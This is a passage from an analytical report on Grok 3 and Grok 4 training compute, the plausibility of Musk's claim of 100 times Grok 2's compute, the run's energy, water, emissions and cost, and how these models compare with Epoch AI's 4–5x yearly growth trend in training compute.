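| 9.2e26 | 4.6e26 | 4.6e26 | The same, with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 |
| 3e27 | Not stated | Not stated | 100 times Grok 2 |

Epoch AI made its estimate by September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it. The estimate of 5e26 FLOP has only one significant digit, and Epoch AI's 4.64e26 for Grok 3 rounds to the same number, so it is hard to tell how much RL the Grok 4 figure includes. Since Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known training run, its total must exceed Grok 3's, but the difference could be anything up to about 9e25 FLOP. Most of the gap between 4e26 and 5e26 therefore comes from the older disagreement about Grok 3 rather than from RL.

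The total of 9.2e26 FLOP is too high for the time available. At 40% utilization, half of that total, 4.6e26 FLOP, takes 319 million H100-hours. At a third as many operations per hour, it takes 958 million, more than Colossus could have delivered between January and July. At that lower rate, the 6e26 total is possible only if RL took up most of the cluster's time.

A reasonable range for Grok 4's training compute is 2.4e26 to 6.7e26 FLOP. The low end takes the bottom of the Grok 3 range, 2e26 FLOP, for pretraining and adds a fifth for RL. The high end takes the top of that range, 5e26 FLOP, and adds a third. A fifth and a third are the two ends of the RL discount.

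### Testing the claim of 100 times Grok 2

At the Grok 4 launch, Musk said that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, giving Grok 4 "100 times more training than Grok 2". Buntz attributes the remark to Musk, while Analytics India Magazine attributes it to Wu. The speaker was almost certainly Musk, because in Metacast's transcript the same speaker also says that Grok 4 would get perfect SAT scores, a line that Analytics India Magazine credits to Musk.

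Taken literally, the claim means 100 × 3.0e25, or 3e27 FLOP. At 40% of the BF16 peak, 200,000 H100s would need:

3e27 ÷ (200,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4) = 3.75e7 seconds, or 434 days

The launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4 were 140 days apart. Faster arithmetic and more chips shorten the run, but not by enough:

| Chips | Format | Days for 3e27 FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s and H200s | BF16 | 434 |
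| The same, plus 30,000 GB200s | BF16 | 315 |
| 200,000 H100s and H200s | FP8 | 217 |
| The same, plus 30,000 GB200s | FP8 | 157 |

The 157-day case gives far too high an estimate of compute. It assumes that the GB200s were working from the first day, but the best available date for when they started is July 22, after Grok 4's launch. It also keeps utilization at 40% in FP8, while Meta and DeepSeek reached 20% or less.

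Grok 3's pretraining could account for 3e26 of the 3e27 FLOP, which would leave 2.7e27 for the months that followed. xAI described the new work as RL, which performs a third as many operations per hour as pretraining. At that rate, 2.7e27 FLOP would take the 200,000-chip cluster more than three years.

Grok 4 could have used at most 1.4e27 FLOP, 48 times as much as Grok 2. This upper bound assumes that every chip in Colossus worked on it from January 2 until the launch, in BF16 and at the same efficiency as pretraining. Those 792 million GPU-hours would have provided 1.1e27 FLOP, and Grok 3's pretraining adds 3e26.

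The claim of 100 times Grok 2's compute is implausible even if the Grok 2 estimate is wrong. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s perform 9.7e26 operations in 140 days. For that to be 100 times Grok 2's compute, Grok 2 must have used less than 1e25 FLOP, under half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But xAI's chart put Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4.

Others have also doubted that xAI had completed a run of even 1e27 FLOP, a third of what the claim implies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls the idea that it had "dubious" and says that other estimates are closer to 1e26. In the same article, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says that a 1e27 run would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. At 40% utilization in BF16, 200,000 H100s would need 145 days. Two months after Grok 4 launched, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would reach 1e27 before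 June 2027, which would have made little sense if xAI had already trained a model with 3e27.

### Where the factor of 100 may come from

Musk probably multiplied two ratios that measure different things. Wu's comments right after the remark suggest that the increase in compute from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining, while the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 was in RL.

An example with round numbers shows why the two tens don't make a hundred:

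| | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 3e25 | Little | 3e25 |
| Grok 3 | 3e26 | 1e25 | 3.1e26 |
| Grok 4 | 3e26 | 1e26 | 4e26 |

Pretraining compute grows tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and RL compute grows tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, as xAI described. Grok 4's total is only 13 times Grok 2's because RL was a small share of Grok 3's compute.

Musk may also have been counting efficiency gains, though xAI never said so. Applying the sixfold efficiency gain from the launch post to the whole 3.6e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP gives an effective total of 2.2e27 to 2.4e27 FLOP, or 72 to 80 times Grok 2, which Musk could have rounded to 100 in a live presentation. However, the post presents the gain as part of the work on RL, and it can't have sped up pretraining that was already complete. Applying it to RL alone gives an effective total of 22 to 30 times Grok 2.

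### Electricity, water and emissions

Epoch AI (2025) also estimated the resources used to train Grok 4, in an analysis announced in its September newsletter. Starting from 246 million H100-hours, it estimated that training used 310 GWh of electricity and about 750 million liters of water, cost $490 million, and emitted about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect).

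The electricity estimate multiplies the hours by four factors:

1. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. For 246 million hours, that comes to 172 GWh.
2. Processors, switches and other equipment raise the total by a factor of 2.03, to 350 GWh.
3. Cooling and losses in power conversion add another 20%, which makes 420 GWh.
4. Average power draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, which leaves 315 GWh.

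Epoch AI rounds this to 310 GWh. An average wind turbine would take 31 years to generate that much, at Epoch's figure of 10 million kWh a year.

Water use has two parts. Generating electricity from natural gas consumes 158 gallons per MWh, or about 0.6 liters per kWh, over the fuel's whole life cycle. Data centers consume another 1.8 liters per kWh on average:

315 million kWh × (0.6 + 1.8) liters = about 754 million liters

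Three quarters of the water estimate therefore comes from an industry average for data centers rather than data from Colossus. xAI's actual consumption depends on its cooling system.

Epoch AI estimates emissions of 154,000 tons of CO2e, about as much as 10,800 Americans emit in a year. It assumes 0.49 kg of CO2e per kWh, a typical value for natural gas. This could be too low for the mobile gas turbines that Colossus relied on heavily, which usually burn more fuel per kWh than large power plants. But the site was also receiving 150 MW from the grid by May 2025, so some of the RL ran on electricity from a different mix of sources.

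Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 3's at 59,200 tons. Dividing the Grok 4 figure by 246 million GPU-hours gives 0.30 kg per GPU-hour, compared with Epoch AI's 0.63. At Epoch AI's carbon intensity, 0.30 kg corresponds to about 600 watts, which is less than the maximum draw of the chip alone. Ignoring servers and cooling would produce a figure this low, as would assuming much cleaner electricity. Epoch AI's figure suits Colossus better because it covers the whole facility and accounts for gas power.

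### Cost

Epoch AI calculates the cost in two ways. The first multiplies the H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The published result of $490 million works out to $1.99 an hour, slightly below the middle of that range.

The second method treats xAI as the owner of the chips. It spreads their purchase price over the time until newer hardware makes them obsolete, charges the training run for its share and adds electricity at $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh. The result is again $490 million. Electricity accounts for $25 million to $63 million of that, which leaves about $1.80 per GPU-hour for the hardware. If a chip and its share of the servers and network cost $40,000, for instance, that rate would cover the price in two and a half years.

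Both methods use the same 246 million GPU-hours, so their matching results support the price per hour but not the number of hours. Epoch AI's narrow range also understates the uncertainty in the price. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour in their study of other companies, which would put Grok 4 between $370 million and $740 million. Anthropic's 2026 rental of Colossus capacity comes to about $5.30 per GPU-hour, but that price covers newer chips and includes xAI's profit.

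### Which factor is weakest

The number of GPU-hours is the least reliable input, and any error in it carries over to every other result. Epoch AI estimates it from what is known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up for Grok 4, and acknowledges "significant uncertainty" in the figure.

The power factors matter less. The 310 GWh estimate multiplies chip power by 2.03 for server equipment and 1.2 for cooling and power losses, but the Epoch AI database uses 1.82 and 1.08 for models released in 2025. These lower factors reduce Grok 4's estimated electricity use by 19%, to 254 GWh. They also imply a peak of 1.38 kW per chip, close to the 1.39 kW in Epoch AI's timeline of the Colossus site, while the higher factors imply 1.71 kW. The 310 GWh figure is therefore probably somewhat high for the number of hours it assumes.

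If Grok 3 used the reported 200 million GPU-hours and Grok 4 shares its base model, then 46 million of Grok 4's 246 million GPU-hours, or 19%, went to RL. Emissions figures in Stanford HAI's AI Index suggest that 200 million is the right number to subtract. Grok 4's emissions are exactly 1.23 times Grok 3's, which matches the ratio of 246 million to 200 million. The index draws on Epoch AI's data on individual models, so Epoch AI probably also uses 200 million for Grok 3, though this doesn't confirm that the number is correct.

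A cluster of 200,000 GPUs delivers 46 million GPU-hours in less than ten days. Such a short run is hard to reconcile with RL "at pretraining scale" unless xAI meant only the size of the cluster. If each GPU performed a third to a fifth as many operations per hour as in pretraining, 46 million GPU-hours would add only 1.3e25 to 2.2e25 FLOP, and Grok 4's total would be about 3.2e26 FLOP.

If RL instead took as many hours as pretraining, Epoch AI's method gives much higher figures:

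| What is counted | H100-hours (million) | Electricity (GWh) | Cost ($ million) | Water (million liters) | CO2e (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's total | 246 | 315 | 490 | 754 | 154,000 |
| The same, without Grok 3's pretraining | 46 | 59 | 92 | 141 | 29,000 |
| Pretraining plus equally long RL | 400 | 512 | 797 | 1,227 | 251,000 |
| The equally long RL alone | 200 | 256 | 398 | 613 | 125,000 |

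The RL stage might use less electricity than an estimate based on its hours, because chips draw less power while they wait for the last answers in a batch. A waiting chip still costs the same per hour, because it can't do other work unless xAI's software reassigns it.

For all the training behind Grok 4, $800 million is a better estimate than $490 million, because the equal-hours reading has better support than Epoch AI's figure of 46 million hours. About half of the $800 million would be the cost of Grok 3's pretraining. Getting from Grok 3 to Grok 4 would have cost xAI about $400 million, or $92 million using Epoch AI's hours.

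### What the cost leaves out

These amounts cover only the computing for Grok 4's final training run, not the full cost of developing the model. They exclude earlier experiments, any models that xAI trained but never released, salaries, the "massive data collection effort" mentioned in xAI's launch post, and the chips used to answer users' questions.

The missing research compute could be the largest omission. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If Epoch AI's $490 million were a similar share of xAI's spending, the total would be between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion. However, the percentages cover all the models each company released over about a year, so that total would include work on other Grok models.

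## How the 4–5x yearly trend line is drawn

Whether 3e26 or 4e26 FLOP was a lot for a 2025 model depends on how fast training compute was already growing. The usual estimate, from a 2024 Epoch AI study, is four to five times a year. That range summarizes several fits, with slopes between 3.3x and 9.5x a year depending on the models and years included.

### Fitting the line

Epoch AI started from its database of notable models, which had compute estimates for 333 models from 2010 to May 2024. A model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art benchmark result, historical importance or many users.

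Compute grew by a factor of billions over those years, so on an ordinary scale the last few models would determine the whole line. Epoch AI therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × release date in years

The slope *b* is the number of factors of ten gained per year, so the yearly growth factor is 10^b. For growth of 4.1x a year, *b* is 0.61.

To get intervals for the slope, Epoch AI drew random samples of models from the data, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line to each sample. The intervals show how much the slope depends on which models are in the database. They don't account for errors that skew all the compute estimates in the same direction.

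Epoch AI defined the frontier as the running top ten, which includes a model if fewer than ten earlier models used more compute. The model stays in the sample after larger models overtake it.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
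| Frontier | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Separate fits for the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave growth rates of 5.3x, 4.9x and 7.1x a year. "Four to five times" is Epoch AI's judgment of what the recent fits have in common. After five years, growth of 5x a year gives about three times as much compute as growth of 4x.

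### How the choices move the slope

The start date matters most for language models. They were small in 2017 and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. A line that starts in 2017 includes this catch-up period and rises 9.5x a year, almost twice as fast as the line from mid-2020.

For frontier models, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line whose slope changes at some date and a line that can also jump. Extra flexibility always improves the fit, so Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes additional parameters and gives better models lower scores. The straight line scored 222, the line with a change of slope 201.5 and the line with a jump 203. The best-fitting date for the change of slope was January 2018, but anything from late 2016 to mid-2019 was plausible. After the slope changes, growth is 4.2x a year without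 a jump and 4.8x with one. Epoch AI preferred 4.2x, though the two scores are so close that 4.8x has nearly as much support.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth was fast at first because early experiments used far less compute than was available, and that it slowed beyond about 1e22 FLOP because developers then needed large dedicated clusters.

The slope also depends on the definition of "frontier." Epoch AI's older definition, which took models well above the average of their two-year window, gives 3.7x a year on the same data instead of 5.3x. Replacing the top ten with any number from the top five to the top 20 barely changes the slope, which stays between 5.15x and 5.44x.

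Earlier studies show how much such choices can change the estimated growth rate. In 2018, OpenAI's Amodei and Hernandez used about 15 models and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 models and found a doubling time of about six months, or 4x a year, for the deep learning era. For the largest models after 2015, it found a doubling time of about ten months, or 2.3x a year.

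### AlphaGo and the treatment of RL

Epoch AI's preferred frontier fit excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017. They learned through reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers the estimated growth after the 2018 break from 4.2x to 3.3x a year (interval 2.8x to 4.1x). Because they are very large and come just before the break, they make the earlier line steeper and the later one flatter. They hardly change a single line fitted from 2010 to 2024, since they fall near its middle.

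Like the AlphaGo systems, Grok 4 generated much of its own training data during RL. Generating data took most of the AlphaGo systems' training compute, but only 4% to 6% of Grok 4's if RL was 17% to 25% of its total, because writing answers takes two of RL's eight operations per parameter for each token. The analogy with AlphaGo is therefore a weak reason to leave Grok 4 out of the trend or count only its pretraining. Removing data generation would lower the estimate by 1.5e25 to 2.5e25 FLOP, much less than the uncertainty about pretraining.

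Epoch AI also did not exclude RL models in general. It named only the two AlphaGo systems as exclusions and kept DeepMind's AlphaStar, which also used RL to learn to play the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar was trained with 1.1e23 FLOP, the most of any model in the trend data when it came out in 2019.

In a later version of those data, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20. Both are far below the 6.6e21 FLOP listed for a 2016 Google translation system, so neither is an outlier any more. Epoch AI may have stopped counting the simulated games or corrected the estimates for another reason.

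It makes sense to count all of Grok 4's RL compute when comparing the model with the trend. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later stages. Total compute and pretraining compute were therefore almost the same for the older models on the line. What counts as training compute is still debatable. Epoch AI also asks whether the total for a model that learns from text written by a larger model should include the compute used to train the larger model.

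### The current version

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, gives training compute growth of 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This trend uses language models that were among the five largest at release, so it isn't a direct update of the 2024 top-ten fit.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives more detail on a 2025 fit of the same kind, which used 42 models and found that compute grew 4.8x a year, with an interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. Release date accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. It accounts for 60% among all notable models since 2010, because that group includes many small models. The regression for that group gives 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), although Epoch AI's headline above it gives 4.4x.

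The criteria for notable models have also changed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now requires 5,000 citations instead of 1,000, and it also admits models that cost more than $1 million to train or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is higher. Selecting models by cost could make the line steeper, because expensive models are mostly recent.

There doesn't seem to be a newer fit for training compute. The work listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* up to November 24, 2026 includes new trends for chip sales and data centers, but not for training runs. The dashboard gives total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year. This suggests that the data end around autumn 2025, so 5x is the current published rate but probably reflects few models from 2026.

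The 4–5x yearly rate describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in frontier compute since 2018 into three of the factors in the hardware formula:

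| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from the logarithm of its growth rate. The number of chips accounts for about 40%, training time for a third and speed for just over a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data for one or more factors. Among models with data for all three, the product grew 4.3x a year.

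Utilization, the remaining factor in the formula, rose by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

Longer training runs can't add to compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). With training time held constant, Epoch AI finds that compute grows 3.2x a year (2.3x to 4.3x), so developers would have to add chips faster to stay on the 5x line.

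### Projecting from a known model

A projection needs a starting point and a growth rate:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

C0 is the compute of the starting model, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years since that model's release. Epoch AI tested its range by starting from GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020. GPT-4 followed 2.8 years later, in March 2023, so at 4x a year:

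3e23 × 4^2.8 = 3e23 × 48.5 = 1.5e25 FLOP

The same calculation works for Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023:

| Model | Years after GPT-3 | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.5e25 | 2.7e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 3.5 | 3.8e25 | 8.4e25 | 5e25 |

The compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the two projections. But the projections aren't true forecasts, because both models were already in the data used to calculate the growth rates. Using only models from before June 2020, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8e24 and 6.7e25 FLOP, and Gemini Ultra between 1.8e25 and 2.6e26. The estimates fall inside these ranges too, but the upper ends are about 9 and 15 times the lower ends, respectively.

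An error in the starting compute, C0, changes every projection by the same proportion, but an error in the yearly growth factor, g, compounds. If both start from the same C0, the 5x projection is 2.2 times the 4x projection after 3.5 years.

### A fitted line and a line of records

Some charts of training compute track only the largest model to date. Poleg plots this running maximum from Epoch AI's estimates in *Frontier training compute*. The line shows the size of the largest known run in any month, but it measures growth poorly because each step depends on just two models.

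Growth rates calculated from one record to the next depend heavily on release timing, as Epoch AI's data shows. GPT-4 held the record at 2.1e25 FLOP until November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo passed it at 2.2e25, an increase of 1.07x a year. A month later, Gemini Ultra reached 5.0e25, and the same calculation gives more than 20,000x a year. A regression through dozens of models averages out these effects of timing. Even five models are too few. Epoch AI got 10.9x a year for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

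The two kinds of line also differ in height, even with the same growth rate. A line fitted to the ten largest models runs through the middle of the group, so a record holder will usually be above it. A projection from GPT-3, the largest language model of its time, starts at the top of the group, so a new model needs more compute to reach it than to reach the fitted line.

### Estimates in place of disclosures

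The data behind the trend have become less reliable because leading developers no longer publish enough details about their models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs above 1e25 FLOP, only nine have the "High-precision" label. Eight have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The regression leaves out models without an estimate, so the fitted growth is too low if they were larger than the remaining models and may be too high if they were smaller.

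The estimates can also change a great deal. GPT-4.5 is at 6.4e25 FLOP on that list but at 2.1e26 in Epoch AI's trend data, more than three times as much. Grok 3 is lower in the trend data, at 3.5e26 instead of 4.6e26. The trend data are probably newer, since they include models up to September 2025. The lower figure for Grok 3 is closer to the hardware estimate of 3e26, and it would leave 1.5e26 FLOP for RL in Epoch AI's total of 5.0e26 for Grok 4.

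Random errors like these partly cancel in a regression, but shared errors don't. If the estimates were accurate in 2020 and had drifted to twice the true values by 2025, measured growth of 5x a year would mean true growth of about 4.4x. Estimates from benchmark scores could cause this drift because they tend to be too high for newer models.

Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, in a summary that includes data from July 2026. If the record had grown 5x a year, it would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by then. The summary may be out of date, or developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate.

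## Where Grok 3 and Grok 4 fall against the trend

Grok 3 is close to the trend of 4–5x growth in training compute a year, and Grok 4 is probably a little below it. Measured from GPT-4, the central estimate of 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3 means growth of 4.0x a year, and 4e26 for Grok 4 means 3.6x. The largest known training run has barely grown since. On the same trend, it would have reached 9 to 21 times Grok 4's compute by December 2026.

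### The two models on the lines

GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP. xAI launched Grok 3 at its livestream 1.933 years later, so the trend predicts:

2.1e25 × 4^1.933 = 3.1e26 FLOP

2.1e25 × 5^1.933 = 4.7e26 FLOP

Grok 4 came 2.32 years after GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3 instead (3e23 FLOP, late May 2020) changes the predictions for both models:

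| Starting model | Feb 2025 at 4x | Feb 2025 at 5x | July 2025 at 4x | July 2025 at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.1e26 | 4.7e26 | 5.2e26 | 8.8e26 |
| GPT-3 | 2.1e26 | 6.0e26 | 3.6e26 | 1.1e27 |

Running the formula backwards gives the yearly growth that each Grok estimate implies:

| Estimate | FLOP | Growth from GPT-4 | Growth from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, low end | 2e26 | 3.2x | 4.0x |
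| Grok 3, central | 3e26 | 4.0x | 4.3x |
| Grok 3, Epoch AI's trend data | 3.5e26 | 4.3x | 4.5x |
| Grok 3, Epoch AI's database | 4.64e26 | 5.0x | 4.7x |
| Grok 3, high end | 5e26 | 5.2x | 4.8x |
| Grok 4, low end | 2.4e26 | 2.9x | 3.7x |
| Grok 4, short RL run (46 million GPU-hours) | 3.2e26 | 3.2x | 3.9x |
| Grok 4, central | 4e26 | 3.6x | 4.1x |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI | 5e26 | 3.9x | 4.3x |
| Grok 4, RL equal to pretraining in FLOP | 6e26 | 4.2x | 4.4x |
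| Grok 4, high end | 6.7e26 | 4.4x | 4.5x |
| Grok 4, Musk's "100 times" Grok 2 | 3e27 | 8.5x | 6.1x |

Grok 4 falls below a trend line of 4x a year starting at GPT-4, on both the central estimate and Epoch AI's. It would be above the line if RL used as many operations as pretraining, or if pretraining alone took the 4.6e26 FLOP that Epoch AI's database gives for Grok 3. Measured from GPT-3, the central estimate is just inside the range. The results differ because training compute grew 4.6x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a 4x line starting at GPT-4 is higher than one starting at GPT-3.

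GPT-3 is the safer starting point because OpenAI published its size and token count, though it gives a wider range of predictions. GPT-4's compute is an estimate with a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. Starting from the top of that interval, even 4x growth would predict 6.4e26 for February 2025, putting Grok 3 far below the trend. Grok 3 would be well above the trend if GPT-4 were at the bottom, since even 5x growth would then predict only 1.8e26.

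The comparison also depends on which release date is used. Epoch AI's model page dates Grok 3 to April 9, 2025, 51 days after the livestream. By then the trend lines from GPT-4 had risen to 3.7e26 and 5.9e26, which would put the central estimate for Grok 3 below both.

Timing also explains most of Grok 4's shortfall. In the 142 days between the two launches, the trend rose by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. If Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining, RL raised total training compute by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3.

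### Why the jump from Grok 2 isn't a faster trend

xAI launched Grok 3 188 days after announcing Grok 2. Ten times the compute in that time is growth of 88x a year, and fifteen times is more than 190x. Neither number describes a pace that xAI or anyone else could keep up, because Grok 2 started far below the line.

When Grok 2 came out in August 2024, the trend from GPT-4 stood at 1.5e26 FLOP for 4x growth and 2.1e26 for 5x. Grok 2's 3.0e25 was a fifth to a seventh of that. The jump to Grok 3 therefore splits into two parts:

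| | Gap to the line in August 2024 | Trend growth over 188 days | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 5x a year | 6.9 | 2.3 | 16 |

Most of the tenfold increase was catch-up, and only a factor of about two was growth that the trend would have required anyway.

xAI was behind its rivals mainly in time. Grok 2 used slightly more compute than GPT-4 but came out 17 months later. The largest known model in August 2024 was still Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5.0e25 FLOP, so the whole industry had fallen below the line from GPT-4. Gemini Ultra is therefore a better baseline than Grok 2 for judging how far Grok 3 moved the frontier. Grok 3 used six times as much compute and came out just over 14 months later, which is growth of 4.4x a year. With Epoch AI's 4.64e26, it is 6.4x.

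A late starter can make a jump like this only once, by quickly buying as much hardware as older companies accumulated over several years. For another tenfold increase in chips, xAI would have needed the equivalent of a million H100s. Colossus 2 passed that mark by June 2026, about 21 months after the first 100,000 came online, which is growth of just under 4x a year.

Musk claimed that Grok 4 had 100 times Grok 2's training, and he treated that jump as a rate of growth. At 88x a year, xAI would have gone from 3e26 FLOP to more than 1e27 by the end of May 2025, and Transformer noted that some people thought xAI had completed a run of that size. The same rate would lead to about 9e29 FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would need 49 years to perform that much computation at 40% utilization in BF16.

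### What one company's run can show

One training run shows that a company could assemble the chips and keep them working together, but it is weak evidence about the growth rate, which is estimated from dozens of models.

A rough calculation suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have little effect on the slope of Epoch AI's 2025 fit. If the 42 models in the fit were spread evenly over five and a half years, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both at three times the fitted value for their dates, removing them would lower the slope from 4.8x to about 4.5x a year. That is well inside the published interval of 4.1x to 5.6x.

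Grok 3 and Grok 4 may not be separate data points. In its 2025 projection of how many models would pass various compute thresholds, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. If Grok 4 started from Grok 3's base model, the two would also count as one model under that rule.

xAI's record also reflects how it divided its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had 615,000 H100-equivalents, probably the fewest of five leading developers, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had 386,000. A run on 100,000 H100s would have taken a quarter of OpenAI's capacity but took about half of xAI's. The developer with the largest known run was thus one of the smaller users of compute, and it got there by concentrating.

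### The trend without xAI

Other companies' known models from the first half of 2025 are well below the lines. The estimates come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, except for the higher GPT-4.5 figure, which is from its later trend data:

| Model | FLOP | Growth from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, mid-2025 list | 6.4e25 | 1.8x |
| GPT-4.5, later data | 2.1e26 | 3.2x |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | 1.6x |
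| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 2.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | 1.5x |

If xAI's models are excluded, the largest known model of early 2025 implies that training compute has grown 2.5x to 3.2x a year since GPT-4. The regression barely changes, because it still includes the fast growth from 2020 to 2023, but recent growth looks much slower.

These figures are weak, however. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate "Speculative" and gives a range of 5e25 to 2e26. It reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The Behemoth figure is preliminary because Meta was still training the model. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a note that Willison (2025) posted, though the company expected later models to be much bigger.

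OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and would have needed about half of them for three months to train a model with 1e27 FLOP. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to run experiments and serve its users. Reasoning methods offered gains for less compute in the meantime.

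A lower trend line fits this period better. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gets 3.5x a year by multiplying growth in spending (about 2.6x a year) by growth in operations per dollar (about 1.35x). Unlike the 4–5x rate, this excludes the effect of longer training runs. If training compute grew 3.5x a year from GPT-4, it would reach 2.4e26 FLOP in February 2025 and 3.8e26 in July. Grok 3 would be above that line and Grok 4 almost exactly on it.

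### The record since Grok 4

As of mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run known to Epoch AI, at about 5e26 FLOP. By early December 2026, 3.73 years after GPT-4, the trend implied:

2.1e25 × 4^3.73 = 3.7e27 FLOP

2.1e25 × 5^3.73 = 8.5e27 FLOP

The known record is 7 to 17 times too low, because of slower growth, missing disclosure or both.

Chips and money were not the obstacle to a training run on the trend line by late 2026. At 40% utilization in BF16, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 could perform 3.7e27 operations in 71 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If companies that rent their chips got the same improvement, the compute available to Anthropic would grow about 6x a year and OpenAI's 4.5x. Much of that compute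 is used to answer users' questions, but such a training run was still affordable.

The best evidence that growth slowed comes from Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining loss curve, which shows how well its base models predict text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a quotation from the article in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP and "in many cases they used considerably less". An Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes RL.

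That is a quarter of the central estimate for Grok 4, though it comes from a leading developer more than a year later. But Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more. Nesov assumes 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5e27 for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Even 1.5e27 would be less than half of what 4x growth required by December 2026.

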